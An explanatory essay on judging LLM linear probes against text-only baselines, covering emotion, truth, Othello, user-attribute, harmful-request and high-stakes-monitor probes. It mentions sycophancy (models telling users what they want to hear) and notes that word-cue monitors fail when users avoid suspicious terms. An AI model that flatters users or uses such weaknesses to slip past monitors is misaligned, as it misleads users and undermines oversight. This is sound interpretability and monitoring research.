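Many probes on large language models look for properties that have little to do with grammar, such as whether a statement is true, what a user feels or whether a request is harmful. To measure how well the words alone predict such a property, researchers usually train a text-only baseline rather than use summed embeddings. This baseline is a classifier that uses counts of words or character sequences and no vectors from the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both always guessing the most common label and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. The paper reports the probe's peak accuracy minus that of the stronger baseline. If the peak is the best of many layers, a lead of a point or two could be luck, unless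 researchers choose the layer on separate data.

### What the baseline has to learn from the labels

A text-only baseline starts with no information about what words mean. Suppose "thankful" occurs in the training examples for gratitude but "appreciative" occurs only in the test set. A probe on summed embeddings can still associate "appreciative" with gratitude because its vector is close to that of "thankful". A classifier on word counts can't use "appreciative" because it has no learned weight for that word. The language model learned both words from far more text than any probe's training set contains, so a probe on its vectors can outperform the baseline simply because the vectors carry information about word meanings.

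A text-only baseline can therefore be too low, and the gap above it can include knowledge about single words. Garg describes this gap as what the model adds "through knowledge from its training or through computation", but only the computation could be evidence of composition.

The text-only baseline has advantages too, such as being free to give each word any weight, so both are worth reporting. *From Encoding to Generation* reports both for its ten emotions. Word counts and input embeddings each scored about 55%, nine points below the probe on layer 11. Since the input embeddings come from the model itself, a lack of information about word meanings is probably not the main reason for the gap, though the early layers may still add information about words that the input embeddings lack.

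The results for individual pairs of emotions, in per cent, are more varied:

| Pair | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid or terrified | 61.4 | 60.3 |
| Angry or furious | 57.2 | 60.9 |
| Devastated or sad | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Sad or hopeful | 88.1 | 97.5 |
| Furious or grateful | 87.5 | 98.0 |

The probe gains nothing on "afraid" and "terrified", which may be impossible to separate reliably. One writer was scared by a mountain lion and another had a tornado come through the area, and either label would suit both. The highest achievable accuracy on the ten-way task is therefore well below 100%, so the probe's nine-point gain is a larger share of the possible improvement than it seems. The probe gains most on "furious" and "grateful", but hardly any grammar is needed for those labels, because it helps just to know that a dented car is bad news and a mother's support is good news.

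### Sycophancy and reasoning

Several comparisons below use the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For a Gemma 3 model, a word-count classifier on the responses had AUCs of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinion questions, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. For a Llama 3.1 model, its AUCs were 0.88 and 0.84, 0.03 to 0.08 below the probes. These gaps show that information about sycophancy is easier for a simple classifier to extract from the models' vectors than from the text. The paper's inference that the vectors contain some structure that is not recoverable from the text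 is too strong, because a model computes its vectors from text and can't add information about it. The probes may also have benefited from the users' messages, since the baseline used only the responses.

Probes can beat a text-only baseline on average but lose to it in some categories, so a claim about one category needs a baseline for that category. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used probes to identify which operation a model was carrying out at each point in its written reasoning. The probes beat the best text-only classifier overall in all three models, but the classifier did slightly better on decomposition (breaking a problem into parts) because models tend to introduce this step with stock phrases.

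### Four published claims

Garg computed baselines for four influential claims about what language models represent. The baselines for places, statements and conversations use counts of short character sequences, and the last two also use word counts. The baseline for the board game Othello uses a description of the moves. Garg scored the baseline for places by R² and the other three by accuracy.

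| Target | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in New York | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Othello square: black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello square: mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| User's age, gender, education or status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

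Garg set the ceiling to 1 when calculating the recovered share of the headroom. That ceiling is exact for Othello, because the moves determine the board. It is probably too high for the other targets, which makes their shares too low. But a better text classifier might raise the floor, which would lower the shares, so they are only approximate.

**Places.** Gurnee and Tegmark had trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from Llama 2's vectors for their names. Spelling alone reveals a lot about location. Some names include a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and places where people speak the same language often have similar-looking names. Even so, the probes recovered 70% of the headroom with the 7-billion-parameter model and 77% with the 70-billion one. For places in the United States, where the floor was 0.46, they recovered 63% and 75%.

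For New York, the floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37. The smaller model scored 0.22, which is below that interval, and the larger model scored 0.36, which is within it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, so the scores don't show that either model has a map of the city. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form such maps, because the largest model did best. Garg points out that the largest model may just make better use of the same cues.

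The worldwide result is good evidence that Llama 2 has learned where places are, but not evidence of composition, since a model can locate Lyon from a single learned fact about the name. Summed embeddings might also predict location well, because the names of neighbouring cities tend to occur in similar contexts.

In Othello, two players place black and white discs, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in an unbroken line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves and found that probes could predict what was on each square. Garg's baseline uses who placed each disc and how long ago, without computing which discs were flipped. Like a bag of words, it includes the parts but leaves out most of their effects on one another.

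This floor correctly predicts about 80% of squares, compared with about 46% for guessing. Garg's linear probe, which classifies each square as black, white or empty, scored 74%, so knowing who placed each disc is more than enough to explain its accuracy. The earlier linear probes of Li and colleagues scored 76% to 79%, also below the floor. With a cruder floor of 62%, which uses only the square's position and the move number, Garg's probe would seem to recover about a third of the headroom between the floor and perfect accuracy.

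Nanda and colleagues had relabelled the squares as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe scored 99% and recovered 92% of the headroom. The scores differ because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. To convert "mine" to "black", a probe has to reverse its answer depending on whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The low score with black and white labels therefore reflects the choice of labels, and the model does represent the board.

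Of the four claims, this one comes closest to showing learned composition, because everything above the floor depends on how moves affect earlier discs. Adding rules of thumb for flips would raise the floor, but the rules would need to be very good to explain 99%.

Marks and Tegmark reported that a single direction in a model's vectors separates true statements from false ones. Within most of their datasets, a word-only baseline predicted truth hardly better than chance. The exceptions were statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, where the baseline scored 0.99 and 0.97 respectively. A probe that does well on those statements may have learned only which numbers tend to come first in true ones.

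Transfer to another dataset is a better test, because cues learned from one kind of wording rarely help with a different kind. Garg trained each word-only baseline on the same statements as the published probe and tested it on the same new statements.

| Training statements | Test statements | Floor | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
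| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the text classifier gets every answer wrong because numbers that make a "larger" statement true make the corresponding "smaller" statement false. The smaller model's probe also gets almost every answer wrong, so it must have learned something much closer to the size of the numbers than to truth. Training on both comparisons makes that shortcut useless, and the resulting probes transferred to translations.

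The third row shows a similar failure with negation. Each test statement repeats a training statement with "not" added and the label reversed, and the larger model's probe scores only 37%. After training on city statements with and without "not", the probes were nearly perfect on negated translations. A probe that ignored "not" would have labelled these the wrong way round, so the vectors must reflect how negation changes the claim. This is evidence of composition, but the case is simple because a short statement leaves little doubt about what "not" applies to.

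**User attributes.** Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2's vectors for a conversation. The probes they applied after asking the model about the user scored 94% to 98%, all within the confidence interval of Garg's floor. A second set, used to steer the model, scored 91% to 96%, below the floor's estimate for all four attributes.

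The user's messages alone predicted the attributes just as well. This is unsurprising, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute. The baseline also relied partly on the style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, for the three attributes where this was possible, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. The probes' scores therefore don't show whether the model represents its user. Testing that would require conversations that don't reveal the attribute.

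### Harmful requests

A probe for harmful requests can look much better than it is when the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, because any difference in style between the collections can produce high accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on prompts collected this way. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, scored between 84% and 100% from counts of words and short word sequences, and mostly above 95%.

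The probes detected only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in two unseen benchmarks, depending on the model and the training data. To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the grammar, which turned "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classed only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the prompts, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%.

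A detector that had only learned the word "bomb" would have passed the first of these tests. The probes instead responded to how the prompts were phrased, which is another kind of word content. They also responded to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained and tested classifiers on such questions from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the same alarming words appear in both groups. For example, the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos always tested the classifiers on a group of related prompts left out of training. The best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, while probes on four models had AUCs between 0.878 and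 0.931.

This is a large lead, but XSTest isn't lexically balanced. The words "Python" and "process" are themselves good evidence that a prompt is harmless. The text-only classifier was trained on fewer than 450 prompts, which may not have included either word, while the language model learned both from its training text. A probe on summed embeddings could show how much of the lead comes from what the model learned about individual words, but Tsatsos did not include one.

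On prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, the text-only classifier's AUC was 0.640 and the probes' ranged from 0.669 to 0.840. The Llama model's probe led the classifier by only 0.03. At their default threshold, the four probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so some of what they detect is the appearance of harm.

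### Queries with misleading words

Researchers can make the test harder by adding words that point to the wrong answer. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, probed four models for what a user's query requires. The probes predict whether the answer needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or comparison, and whether the request changes something in the world, for example by making a booking. A query counts as correct only if all three predictions are right.

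In the ordinary data, many of the queries came in families of eight that shared a scenario but covered all eight combinations of labels, which made the topic less useful as a cue. Choo and colleagues put each family entirely in either the training data or the test data, so a classifier couldn't benefit from having trained on the same scenario.

They then collected 220 misleading queries. One mentions a report with the title "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests looking up live data, but the query already contains the answer. These are the results in per cent:

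| Classifier | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Separate sentence encoder | 84.1 | 37.3 |
| Probes on the four models | 92.5 to 94.8 | 58.2 to 62.3 |

The sentence encoder is a useful addition because it has learned word meanings from a large amount of text. It did no better than word counts on the misleading queries, so lack of vocabulary doesn't seem to limit the text-only classifiers.

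For the Llama model, the probe's lead over the best baseline grew from 8 points on ordinary queries to 22 on misleading ones. The gap between that baseline and a ceiling of 100% grew proportionally more, so the share of the gap that the probe recovered fell from 57% to 36%. The probe's own score fell by 34 points. The misleading queries therefore give better evidence that the probe uses more than the baselines' cues, but they also show how far it still depends on such cues.

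Results differ a lot across the three predictions. When queries had a misleading cue about whether the request changes the world, the Llama probe classified 97% of them correctly and word counts 79%. This label depends on the words by definition, because Choo and colleagues assigned it from the explicit verb, so "find a hotel" changes nothing even if the user plans to book one. The probe scored 67% and word counts 44% at predicting whether the query needs calculation or comparison. Language models wrote and screened all the misleading queries, which may limit their variety.

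### Held-out phrasings and a deliberate leak

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether a model represents what a user wants from a message. In each pair of messages, the user shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and the final sentences are identical. An earlier clause shows whether the user wants recognition ("I'm proud of this one") or criticism ("Be blunt"). The probe uses the vector at the point where the model's reply would begin, so the information has to come from earlier in the text.

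Each intention had eight phrasings. Kwon trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each phrasing. A random split would have put the same clauses in both the training and test data, and a classifier could have memorised them. On the held-out phrasings, a bag-of-words classifier scored 48%, about chance. The probe on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24.

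Kwon also ran a version with a deliberate leak, in which the words of the opening clause revealed the label. There the probe scored 100% at every layer, which shows that the words of the clause have already reached the probed position by layer 6. The lower score of 74% in the main experiment therefore can't be due to missing words, so the later layers must make the intention easier to recognise across different phrasings. In other studies, a perfect score from the earliest layers may mean that the probe is relying on a leak.

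The bag-of-words score of 48% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier failed partly on words absent from its training data. If "flaws" occurs in training and "weaknesses" in the test, the new word still indicates what the user wants, and a classifier using summed embeddings might well detect the similarity. Grouping by phrasing rules out memorised wording but not knowledge of similar words. The accuracy at layer 24 could therefore come from the combined meanings of the words, without any use of their grammatical relations.

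Kwon checked some simpler explanations. One was that the probe detected an explicit request, which only the users who wanted criticism had made. When both kinds of user made explicit requests, probes on four models still scored 90% to 100%, compared with 69% for the bag of words. Another was that the probe detected warmth. Kwon tested this with messages that only implied the intention, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present. A probe trained on warm messages scored 63% to 83% on neutral ones. This is above chance but well below 100%, so tone probably accounts for some of the probe's success.

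Each of these designs removes a different advantage of the words:

| Design | What it rules out | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Test data from another source | Cues specific to one dataset | Word meanings that apply to both |
| Misleading words | Reliance on the obvious cue | Other informative words |
| Whole phrasings held out | Memorised wording | Similar words in the new phrasing |
| Same words, different label | All word content | Simple rules about word order |

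Only the last design, the lexically balanced task, reduces the word-only baseline to chance. It is hard to apply to emotions or harmful requests because reordering the words in such texts rarely changes their label. Transfer is probably the most practical alternative, especially with a summed-embedding baseline trained and tested on the same data to estimate how much word meanings contribute.

### Detecting a property and explaining a model

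Whether a probe's reliance on words matters depends on the probe's purpose. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a monitor for conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as those about medical treatment. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, so McKenzie and colleagues had it invent situations first and then write messages for them. They also used a bag-of-words classifier to remove examples that depended on giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial". They tested the probes on six outside datasets.

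The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues propose filtering conversations with a probe first and passing uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more compute.

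For a monitor, it doesn't matter much whether the probe detects harm through grammar or vocabulary. On one set of medical dialogues, probes that scored a conversation by its most alarming token or short passage did nearly as well as those that used all of it, perhaps because a few specific words are enough to identify high stakes there. If those words are reliable signs, a monitor should use them. The text-only baseline is then a practical alternative to the probe, and if it works equally well, there is little reason to give the monitor access to the model's internal vectors.

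However, a detector that relies on word cues can fail when users phrase things differently or deliberately avoid suspicious terms. Wang and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on familiar data but nearly useless on some new data. Tsatsos found that thresholds don't carry over either. One that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. High accuracy from words can be enough for deployment, but only if it holds up in tests on realistic new data.

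High probe accuracy, even on new data, is not enough to establish what a model represents. A probe for angry messages could work on every dataset because angry people use the same words in all of them. To argue that the model has computed something more, a researcher has to show that the probe succeeds where those words don't help. A modest score on such a test can be more informative than a near-perfect score on ordinary text.

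A probe's success doesn't show that the model acts on the information. In Kwon's experiments, the probe identified the user's intention perfectly, but the Qwen model respected a wish for recognition in only 65% of its replies and offered unrequested feedback in the rest. Kwon then changed the model's vectors during generation. Adding the average difference between the two kinds of message at layer 24, where the probe did best, didn't help. Adding the direction that a linear probe used at layer 30 raised the figure to 98%. The model can therefore act on a direction closely related to the intention, but the layer where the probe scored highest was the wrong place to look for it.
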